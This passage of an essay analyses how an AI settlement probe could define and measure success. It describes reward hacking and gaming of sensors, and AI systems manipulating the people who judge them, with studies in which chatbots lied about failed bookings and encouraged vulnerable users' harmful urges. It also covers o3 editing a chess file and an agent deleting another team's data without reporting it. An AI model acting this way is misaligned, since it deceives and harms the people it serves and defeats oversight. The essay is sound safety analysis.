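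Vallentyne also describes a middle course, in which the judges are the members of whatever society is in question, as they would be if they were fully informed, rational and benevolent. The standard still changes with the society, but less freely. For a probe, most of the protection would come from requiring benevolence, which the designers would have to define before launch, so part of the standard would be fixed.

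### A body built for 0.6 g

The settlers' bodies could change as well as their opinions. Hein and Baxter discuss *pantropy*, the science-fiction writer James Blish's word for altering people before conception to suit another world. Its appeal is that changing people should be cheaper than changing a planet.

Suppose that a planet's gravity is 0.6 times Earth's, and that the probe raises settlers whose bones, muscles and hearts suit it, although nobody knows how to design such bodies. On Earth, a settler would weigh $1/0.6\approx1.67$ times as much as usual. Dole's upper limit for gravity was 1.5 times what our bodies are used to. The equivalent limit for this settler would be $1.5\times0.6=0.9\,g$, so Earth would fail a version of Dole's list adapted to the settler.

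If the probe asked people at launch whether they would live on this planet, many would say no, but many of the same people would agree that it was a good home for someone with the settlers' altered bodies. They might still object to creating such people at all, perhaps because the settlers could never live comfortably on Earth. By the time the probe arrives, people on Earth might find the alteration as ordinary as vaccination, or they might have banned it decades earlier, so the same settlement could pass or fail depending on their view. The settlers would presumably call their home excellent and Earth unbearable.

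A fixed reference can handle much of this if the designers fix a principle and let the facts about the settlers vary. In Koons's example, the same teasing can be harmless to a thick-skinned person and cruel to a sensitive one, yet the rule against cruelty is the same for both. Likewise, a rule against making people live where their bodies suffer would favour 1 g for us and 0.6 g for the altered settlers, though it would not show whether the probe should have altered them.

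Some people might deny that the settlers were human. In James Hogan's *Voyage from Yesteryear*, a novel that Hein and Baxter review, a visitor from Earth to a colony founded by machines remarks that the colonists are "not really people like us". The visitors' ship carries an ordinance declaring that the colonists have souls. Hogan's colonists have ordinary bodies, but in Blish's story "Surface Tension", a crew that crashed on a planet of Tau Ceti creates microscopic people to live in its puddles. Sixteen generations later, their descendants build a two-inch wooden spaceship to find out what lies beyond the water.

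A genetic test would probably exclude Blish's puddle-dwellers, although they are curious, cooperative and good at engineering. An ancestry test might include too much. In Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which Hein and Baxter also describe, the last humans scatter spores that will grow into simple organisms with a tendency to evolve towards human nature. A probe that counted any descendant as human could classify a pond of these organisms as a successful settlement.

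Asking the reference group doesn't resolve this, because the designers must first decide who belongs to it. Altered settlers would vote to include themselves, and people at launch might vote to exclude them. A more workable rule would let anyone who descends from human genetic material and can understand the question judge the settlement. This rule should decide only who judges, not whose welfare counts, since a baby's welfare counts even though it can't understand the question.

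Physical thresholds don't avoid the problem. NASA's radiation limit, for example, might be far too strict or too lax for an altered body.

### What a fixed reference shuts out

The main objection to a fixed reference is that people learn. A definition that appeals to idealised judgement can answer part of this objection. Suppose that people at launch reject orbiting habitats because they expect children to grow up sickly there, and that fifty years of healthy children prove them wrong. The probe can then work out what those people, with the same values, would have said had they known the children would be healthy.

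It's much less clear that this would work for moral learning. Koons argues that people have no "innocent" dispositions for reflection to reveal, because upbringing and earlier commitments affect how they respond even under ideal conditions. Someone committed to animal rights and someone who isn't could know the same facts about painless slaughter, imagine them equally vividly, and still disagree. Designers from 1894 might have changed their minds about votes for women after enough reflection, or they might have found better arguments for their original view. A probe couldn't tell which would have happened by giving its model of them more facts.

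A fixed reference can also commit the settlers to an ideal that makes them unhappy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would rate every period of it at −10. Similarly, people at launch might want a colony of tireless explorers, and the probe could impose that ideal on settlers who wanted to stay at home and garden.

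Such a mistake could last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do anything a human can would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals without error and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital error correction would keep the stored goals intact, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents. If an AI's goals may have drifted, the institution running it could start a fresh copy with the original values, explain the situation and ask for its decision. Forethought's example goals include "Always do what some particular group of humans would have wanted", which is a fixed reference.

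Forethought's longest estimates assume an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up and that can defend itself. A lone probe would start with far fewer places to keep its copies, but it would have no rivals at its destination, and the first settlers would depend on it for air. Forethought sees danger in preserving badly chosen or inflexible values, but notes that humane values and liberal democracy may need some stability to survive. After a thousand years, for example, settlers might be grateful for a fixed rule against slavery.

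A fixed standard could also influence the people who live under it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each rely on a personal AI assistant. $V$ is a person's values, $M$ is the assistant's picture of those values, and $E$ is the values that would suit present conditions. Without the terms for random exploration and the influence of neighbours, the model is

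$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

The assistant updates its picture at a rate $\lambda$. It also pulls the person towards that picture with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the person towards $E$ with strength $w$. If conditions change steadily by $v$ at each step, the person's values eventually follow at a constant distance:

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

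With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, people lag three times as far behind conditions as they would without the assistant. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly ($\lambda=0.01$), they lag 21 times as far behind. A probe with a fixed reference has $\lambda=0$. If it also uses that reference to guide the settlers' daily lives, their values fall further behind as long as conditions keep changing. Designers could reduce the effect by using the fixed reference only to test the settlement, not to teach the settlers.

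But the model assumes that some set of values suits each environment, and that people do better as their own values get closer to it. In the tunnel town, those values may be patience and low expectations. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no claims about what people should value, and the model provides no way to tell whether settlers have learned something or given up.

### When the settlement shapes its judges

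That distinction is the main difficulty for a moving reference. Carroll and colleagues compare several ways to score an outcome when people's preferences change. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that someone in the state of mind $\theta$ gives to period $t$. The scorer can be the person at the start, the person at each moment, or the person at the end:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)\qquad U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

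Suppose life in the tunnels stays exactly the same for four generations. People at launch would score each generation's life at −1. The first generation of settlers scores it 0, the second 1, the third 2 and the fourth 3, because each finds it more normal than the last did, without anyone being deceived. The total is −4 by the launch standard, 6 if each generation judges its own life, and 12 if the fourth generation judges all four.

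Social scientists and philosophers call this kind of change an *adaptive preference*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and said they had felt no anger about their situation until a government programme got them talking about it.

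Getting used to a condition isn't always a mistake. A useful test is whether the condition still harms people after they stop minding it. The women in Andhra Pradesh were still malnourished, but a body built for 0.6 g works well at that gravity, so the settler who loves it doesn't have an adaptive preference. The test works for hunger, disease and early death, which a doctor can find without asking anyone's opinion, but it helps less with a settler who has never seen an open sky and doesn't miss it.

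Elster thought a preference was less open to this suspicion if the person was free to do otherwise. A probe could apply that by building a second, different habitat and letting settlers try both. Nussbaum rejected people's own reports as a sufficient test and listed things that every person should be able to do, such as live a life of normal length and take part in political choices. Each has a minimum threshold, which isn't physical and doesn't depend on what people say they want.

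The problem is harder under *value learning*, the proposal that an AI should find out what the people it looks after value and pursue that. This gives the AI a definite target as long as people's values don't depend on what the AI does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls it *performative target shift* when an AI's actions alter the values by which people will judge it. A Founder could hardly avoid this. If it shows the children pictures of forests, they may grow up longing for trees, and if it doesn't, they may be content with corridors. It can't choose between these by aiming to do what the settlers will value, because each choice would suit the settlers it produced.

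Designers could try to remove the AI's influence by asking what preferences people would have developed if the AI had done nothing, and judging outcomes by those. That makes some sense for an adult with an assistant, but if a Founder did nothing there would be no settlers. Carroll and colleagues compared eight options, including this one, and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

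The settlers' existence raises a further problem, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Many of our choices affect who will be born as well as how well they live. A couple who wait ten years to have a child will have a different child. Somebody born in poor conditions usually can't say that waiting would have been better for them, because they would never have existed. Nearly everyone in the tunnel town may be glad to be alive, and if asked whether the settlement was a success, they may think they are being asked whether they should have been born.

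Frozen embryos make this slightly easier, because the probe could thaw the same embryo now or thirty years later, in a better habitat. A settler from the tunnels could then reasonably complain that the probe should have waited. But if the probe chose among embryos to suit the habitat, or designed new genomes, a different choice would have produced different people. Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live in either of two outcomes, the one with worse lives is worse, even if the people are different. A probe could apply that principle to a choice between two groups of 110 settlers. The principle does not cover a choice between 110 settlers and 5,000, and Parfit never found a theory for such cases that satisfied him.

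One compromise would be to give every period some weight. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of past, present and future values. Designers could extend this to generations, although settlers are not later versions of the people who launched the probe. For the tunnel town, equal weights on the launch score of −1 and the settlers' scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give an average of 1. If people at launch get 70% of the weight and the four generations share the rest equally, the average is $0.7\times(-1)+0.3\times1.5=-0.25$. With a pass mark of zero, the town succeeds under the first weighting and fails under the second, and the people at launch choose which weighting to use.

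### Disagreement within a group

Choosing one group at one time still doesn't produce one opinion. A majority vote settles a yes-or-no question unless there is a tie, but it can fail to pick a winner among three or more options. Suppose the group is asked where the probe should build, and it splits into equal thirds. One third ranks the options planet, dome, station; another ranks them dome, station, planet; and the last ranks them station, planet, dome. Two-thirds of the group then prefer the planet to the dome, two-thirds the dome to the station, and two-thirds the station to the planet. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

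A pass-or-fail test avoids such cycles, but its result can depend on how the probe divides up the question. Imagine that a place is livable if it is both healthy and free, and that three settlers judge it like this:

| Settler | Healthy? | Free? | Livable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The settlement passes both conditions if the probe has the settlers vote on each one, but fails by two votes to one if the probe asks them whether the place is livable. Each of the three settlers has answered consistently, so the designers must decide before launch which question the probe will ask.

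Some apparent disagreements may not be real, because the same person can express different moral preferences at different times. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) points out that alignment methods generally collect people's feedback only once. A probe could ask the same settlers again a month later. If a tenth of them changed their answers, a difference of a few percentage points between two generations would be weak evidence that the settlement's values had changed.

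Voting rules also don't determine how much each group should count. If eight billion people on Earth and 110 settlers had one vote each, the settlers would have about 0.0000014% of the vote, so pooling the groups would effectively ignore them. If the probe required a majority in each group, either could block the settlement. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes a similar point about proposals to align AI with whatever principles emerge from a fair process. The idea is more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but somebody still has to define "fair".

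For Vallentyne, an act is wrong if all the judges would disapprove of it, permissible if all would approve, and neither if they would disagree. Vallentyne thinks a theory can still be acceptable if it leaves some cases undecided, as long as there aren't too many. A probe would still have to do something while its judges disagreed. Before the births, it could wait and improve the habitat. Once there were children, waiting would mean raising them in a place that some of the judges had rejected.

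## How each kind of definition can be gamed or manipulated

Once the designers have decided whose judgement counts, a probe can win those people's approval by building a better settlement or by changing what they think of the one they have. A probe can game physical thresholds in a similar way, for example by warming a thermometer instead of the building, which takes much less energy.

### What contentment costs

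If success is defined by human judgement, the probe can influence the judges or alter its own model of them, which may take less effort than building a good habitat. A probe that tries to maximize approval therefore has a reason to do this instead of improving the habitat.

Suppose that good habitats cost 100 units of material and labour, and that 90% of settlers would approve of them. Raising the same settlers to expect very little costs 10 units, and 95% of them approve of whatever they get. The cheaper plan produces the contented colony. If the probe scores each plan by its approval rate, minus $\lambda$ for every unit it spends, the scores are

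$$U_{\text{good habitats}}=0.90-100\lambda\qquad\qquad U_{\text{low expectations}}=0.95-10\lambda$$

Low expectations come out ahead by $0.05+90\lambda$. They win even if resources are free, and by more as resources get scarcer.

Raising the pass mark makes things worse. If the designers require 80% approval, both plans pass and the probe can choose between them only by cost. If they require 93% to be careful, the good habitats fail and only the contented colony passes.

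Designers could instead subtract a penalty for lowering expectations, and any penalty above $0.05+90\lambda$ would reverse the choice. But the probe would need a definition of "lowering expectations" that excluded ordinary upbringing, in which parents teach children that they can't have everything.

The result depends on the invented numbers. If low expectations led to only 85% approval, a probe with plenty of resources would build the good habitats. A probe that had enough resources for both plans might carry them both out, for 110 units and perhaps 99% approval, and its settlers would at least be well housed. The bad version of the contented colony is most likely when the probe is short of resources or stops making improvements once it passes the test.

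### Approval as a goal and as evidence

A probe has a reason to manipulate settlers into approving of their settlement only if its goal is to get their approval. If its goal is for them to live well, and it treats their answers as evidence of how they live, lowering their expectations would gain it nothing and would make that evidence less reliable.

This is a good reply, and it probably describes the probe that most designers would want. But "live well" then needs a meaning that doesn't depend on what the settlers say. If the designers have defined success as 80% of settlers saying yes, a probe that raises contented settlers meets the condition without faking anything, because the settlers do approve.

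If a probe's goal is a physical threshold, such as air at 20 °C, warming the thermometer does not achieve it, so a probe that understands the goal has no reason to do so. If success is defined by the settlers' reports, however, the probe could actually achieve it by changing their minds. Defining success by the judgement of the people at launch avoids this, though the probe's model of those people could still be distorted.

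### Learning that an agent can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) expresses the difference between finding out a goal and influencing it as a mathematical condition. The paper considers an agent that is still learning which *reward function*, or rule for scoring outcomes, it should pursue, while already acting on what it has learned. Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ gives $P(R\mid h,\rho)$, the probability that $R$ is the right reward function after that history.

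The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not change. There must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

$\xi$ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but not which reward function goes with which $\mu$.

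A weaker condition concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h)$ be the average of all the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability after history $h$. The process is *unriggable* if

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ that the agent could follow, from the beginning and from any later point. If the agent can push this average towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, the process is *riggable*.

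Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. Banking is easier and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. If the parents always agree, the child can only find out what they think, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. A probe would be in the same position if it could take its standard from either the people in the tunnel town or those on the space station, and already knew what each group would say.

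An agent that can rig its own learning may act against every goal it might turn out to have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her and scores 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have been better for both a future banker and a future doctor.

The agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated agent in a small grid that contained two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor". Both careers stayed equally likely until the agent asked, so it learned never to ask and went straight for the money. It rated this plan at 4.9, but the plan scored −0.1 by the standard the mother would have given. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The equivalent would be a probe that never surveyed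 the settlers because it could predict they would ask for more space.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, as a chess example in the paper shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory rather than a black one is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

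A probe could do something similar by choosing, before it surveys the star system, a nursery programme that teaches children to love whichever kind of home the survey favours. If planets and stations were equally likely to be the better option, the programme would leave the average demand for each unchanged, but it would ensure that the settlers wanted what was easy to build. Many people would call that a sensible upbringing, so even with definitions that detect influence, designers still have to decide which influence is wrong.

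Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy using the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent that must maximise "the reward that was written in this envelope an hour ago" can't change its goal, but if the reward is the one that *will* be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. The safe version refers to the reward that people would have written if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still scribble in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what they would have written.

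This safety requires the designers to settle a great deal before launch, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Earth could revise the instructions, or the settlers could vote to change the standard, the probe could therefore try to influence those decisions.

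### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI's incentive to change people's preferences depends on how far ahead it plans. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would rate the first at −100, but it would turn him into a believer, and he would rate each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them reaches a positive total at the third conspiracy theory.

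They prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the AI can get a higher average rating after changing the person than it ever could before, the change is worthwhile over a long enough planning horizon, however much it lowers ratings at first.

A settlement could last for centuries, so early misery might count for little in a sum of its residents' ratings. Suppose that every generation in good habitats rates its life at 3. Under a programme to lower expectations, the first generation suffers and rates its life at −10, but each later one rates its life at 4. The programme's total is lower for the first 13 generations, equal at the fourteenth and higher after that. A probe that added up ratings over a thousand years would choose the programme.

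Planning less far ahead removes the incentive for slow schemes but can create incentives for quick ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which only a short-sighted system would choose because it gains clicks now but loses trust later. A probe that considered only the next year also couldn't build a settlement.

Another of their proposals allows the AI to act only if a person, in every state of mind they could end up in, would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. They call such policies *unambiguously desirable*. This rule would permit teaching or therapy that everyone involved would welcome both before and after it. But in several of their examples, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing. For a Founder before the births, that means leaving the embryos frozen, and an objection from one possible kind of settler would be enough to require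 it.

### Training on approval

Researchers have observed AI systems learning to manufacture approval on a small scale. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had other language models play users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that the simulated users had rated highly or poorly.

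In one setting, users wanted a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges. When only 2% of the users were gullible or over-dependent, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else proper advice.

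The safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training mix, even as 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Simulated users are easier to fool than many real people, and Williams and colleagues ran no trial with humans. But a similar problem later reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the training that limited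 flattery. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

The targeting that Williams and colleagues observed would be especially useful to a probe that had to reach a pass mark. With 110 settlers and a pass mark of 80%, the probe needs 88 approvals. If it has 87, it needs to change only one settler's mind, and it can choose whoever is easiest to sway. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the AI usually knows nothing about the individual rater, but a Founder would have known every settler since birth.

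### How easily an AI changes minds

Lowering expectations takes only 10 units in the example because the example assumes that persuasion requires few resources. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which people first receive a message and then accept it. Recent experiments suggest that AI is very good at getting people to accept a message but much less good at getting them to receive it in ordinary life.

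The evidence on acceptance comes from four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

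The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it matched debaters who had trained against it. Designers could impose the same limit on a probe, but it would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it could talk to the settlers throughout their childhood.

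An AI changed people's opinions far less when it had to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, one group got a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which it openly argued with them.

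Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations on the researchers' main scale), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations). The researchers measured the larger effect straight after the conversation, so some of it may have faded later.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the covert arguments affected only the other 60%, the effect on those people was about $0.034/0.60\approx0.057$, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Those people encountered the arguments in only a few conversations, usually as a passing remark.

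A Founder would choose the lessons, the stories and the pictures on the wall, so it could raise the subject whenever it liked. The children would have no newspaper or neighbour to contradict it. The small covert effect therefore gives little reassurance about a colony that the probe runs.

Neither experiment tested whether an AI can make people content with a bad home. People can change their minds about a policy without any physical discomfort, but settlers persuaded to accept a cold room would still be living in the cold. Research on adaptive preferences, in which deprived people reported few complaints without any AI to persuade them, is better evidence that people can become content with bad conditions. In the contented colony, hardship and habit might account for much of the settlers' contentment, and the probe might only need to avoid telling them that anything better was possible.

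### Passing a physical test on paper

A physical-threshold definition gives the probe an incentive to manipulate a reading whenever its reward depends on that reading. Suppose a habitat holds 100,000 cubic metres of air and has 20 thermometers. Warming one cubic metre around each would produce 20 perfect readings while heating only one five-thousandth of the air. Extra thermometers help against faults, but if the probe installs and maintains them all, their agreement is weak evidence that the whole habitat is warm.

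If the goal is defined by thermometer readings instead of the air's temperature, an honest probe loses its reason to leave the thermometers alone. Designers may still want to use readings because, as de Blanc pointed out, a reading keeps its meaning when the probe changes its model of physics.

AI systems have already changed a record instead of the thing it recorded. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

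A probe can also pass with accurate readings by meeting a condition only where and when someone checks it. NASA's carbon dioxide limit of 3 mmHg is an average over an hour, so air at 9 mmHg for 20 minutes and at zero for the other 40 would meet it. If the designers require 110 living people on the settlement's twentieth anniversary, the probe can thaw 110 embryos the year before. It could also keep one room clean and put the dust sensor there.

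Designers can make a physical threshold harder to game by requiring it to hold everywhere and at all times, and by checking it at places and times the probe can't predict. The probe could predict these if it made the random choices itself, so they would have to come from another source, such as settlers carrying portable gauges. Settlers can't provide these checks until they have been born.

### How often current systems cheat

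Gaming here means *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports this behaviour in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has actually exploited the test, and a settlement probe's report of its own success would be open to the same doubt.

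Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

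One agent in the tests had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It met the physical threshold, an amount of free space, by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Faisal also lists tampering with the scorer among the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan counts.

The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But a Founder would perform a very large number of tasks. If it had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, the probability of it cheating at least once in 100 tasks would be $1-0.992^{100}\approx0.55$. The real figure could be much lower, because Gray Swan looks for situations that tempt an agent, or higher, because nobody has tested an agent alone for a century.

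If a probe consisted of many agents, they could also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents that rarely cheated alone saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of them cheated too. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. If one construction robot faked a pressure test, the probe might need to catch it and also keep the method out of the records that its other robots used.

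### Four points of attack

Gaming and manipulation can enter at different places, and some of the attackers are people.

| Point of attack | Definitions at risk | Possible attackers | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Physical thresholds, and any judgement that relies on readings | The probe, or settlers with access to the sensors | Portable gauges, or illness that the readings can't explain |
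| The people who judge | Settlers' reports and behaviour | The probe, or a group of settlers | Different answers from people with another upbringing |
| The model of people | Predicted and idealised judgement | The probe, or whoever built the model | Real answers that contradict its predictions |
| Messages from an authorised group | Any definition that accepts changes after launch | Anyone who can pass as that group | A second authority that contradicts the first |

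Physical thresholds have the fewest weak points, because the list cannot be revised after launch and only the instruments are open to manipulation. Human-referring definitions share that weakness. A reference group on Earth, or a model of one, judges the settlement from a description the probe compiles from its readings, so false readings will lead even honest judges to approve of the wrong thing.

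A probe could also increase the approval rate by adding new judges, without changing anybody's mind. If 60 of 110 settlers approve, the rate is about 55%. Raising another 140 children to be content would bring it to 80% (200 of 250), even though the original settlers would be no happier than before.

The model of people can fail without any tampering. Suppose the probe considers 1,000 designs, 60% of people would really approve of each one, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 23 designs will have a predicted approval above 80%, and the highest prediction will probably be about 92%. If the probe picks the design with the highest prediction, it is mostly picking the largest error, and the settlement will look successful until someone asks the settlers.

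If the probe accepts new instructions, an outsider could pose as the mission's governing body and tell it that 50% approval is enough, or that a different group of people now counts. The probe could require a secret code, but the code could leak during Özkural's 132-year flight, and the organisation that held it could split in two or cease to exist. Asking Earth for confirmation would take another 24 years. Ignoring all messages would prevent this kind of manipulation, but the probe would also miss any corrections from Earth.

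Settlers could also exploit the definition. Williams and colleagues note that some users may give dishonest feedback to steer an AI. If the settlers knew that the probe would keep improving the habitat until 80% of them approved, they would have a reason to keep saying no even if they were comfortable. The probe would then record a false rejection, though the settlers might consider their answers fair bargaining.

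### What the settlers would have said

Most of these attacks on people would fail if the probe judged the settlement by opinions that it couldn't have influenced. A do-nothing baseline would leave a Founder with no settlers to consult, but the method that Armstrong and colleagues propose doesn't require one. Designers can choose any default policy $\pi$, and the agent pursues the goal that it would have learned by following it:

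$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

In the grid experiment, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would have said in that case. A Founder's default could be an upbringing programme the designers wrote before launch, with set lessons, an honest account of life on Earth and a list of the habitat's known faults. The probe would judge the settlement by what children raised under that programme would have said about it, regardless of what it had taught the real children.

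Suppose that 90% of those imagined children would approve of the good habitats and 20% would approve of the poor ones. Lowering the real settlers' expectations would still take 10 units, but approval of the poor habitats would stay at 20%. The contented colony would fail the test, so the probe would have no reason to lower expectations.

The designers would put their own values into the default programme, since no upbringing is neutral. Like a fixed reference, the test could also exclude what the real settlers had learned for themselves.

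Since the imagined children never exist, the probe has to predict their answers, and errors in its model of people become the main danger. It could check its predictions by raising a few real children on the default programme. But those children would live alongside the others in the probe's care, and the probe would have something to gain from their answers.

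## Definitions that combine physical thresholds with human judgement

Designers can combine a list of thresholds with an appeal to human judgement. Each could make up for some of the other's weaknesses, because persuasion can't lower a carbon dioxide sensor's reading, and informed people can object to a poison that the list omits. But the designers must then decide what the probe should do when the two disagree.

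Let $T(x)=1$ if an outcome $x$ passes the list and 0 if it doesn't, and let $J(x)=1$ if the reference group would find it livable and 0 if it wouldn't. Designers could combine them in at least four ways:

| Combination | Rule | When the list and people's judgement disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Revisable list | Success means $J(x)=1$, and the probe uses $T$ as its current test for that | The probe corrects the list |
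| Both tests | Success means $T(x)=1$ and $J(x)=1$ | The outcome fails |
| List as evidence | The probe works out from $T$ what its designers probably wanted, and pursues that | The probe avoids plans that its designers might plausibly have rejected |
| Confirmation | The probe takes only reversible steps until authorised people approve an irreversible one | Those people decide |

### A list that the probe can correct

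With a revisable list, people's judgement defines success and the thresholds are a practical way to test for it, as with the limits for Mars Special Regions. At time $t$, the probe uses whichever list it expects to make the least costly mistakes, given its evidence $E_t$:

$$T_t=\arg\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\Big[c_A\,\mathbf{1}[T(x)=1,\,J(x)=0]+c_R\,\mathbf{1}[T(x)=0,\,J(x)=1]\ \Big|\ E_t\Big]$$

Here $c_A$ is the cost of a false acceptance and $c_R$ the cost of a false rejection. If people would approve of a particular place with probability $p$, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_A$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,c_R$. The probe should therefore accept the place only if

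$$p>\frac{c_A}{c_A+c_R}$$

A designer who requires 95% confidence implicitly treats a false acceptance as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. People can debate that ratio more easily than the confidence threshold.

On the toxic-dust planet, a probe that discovered the poison would rightly add a limit for it. On the thin-air planet, it would rightly replace the pressure minimum with an oxygen minimum. But if the probe's model of people wrongly predicted that they would enjoy tiny rooms, the probe would also reduce the minimum floor space. A list that the probe can rewrite whenever it conflicts with the model can't protect against the model's errors, so this combination mostly replaces the problem of writing a correct list with the problem of building an accurate model.

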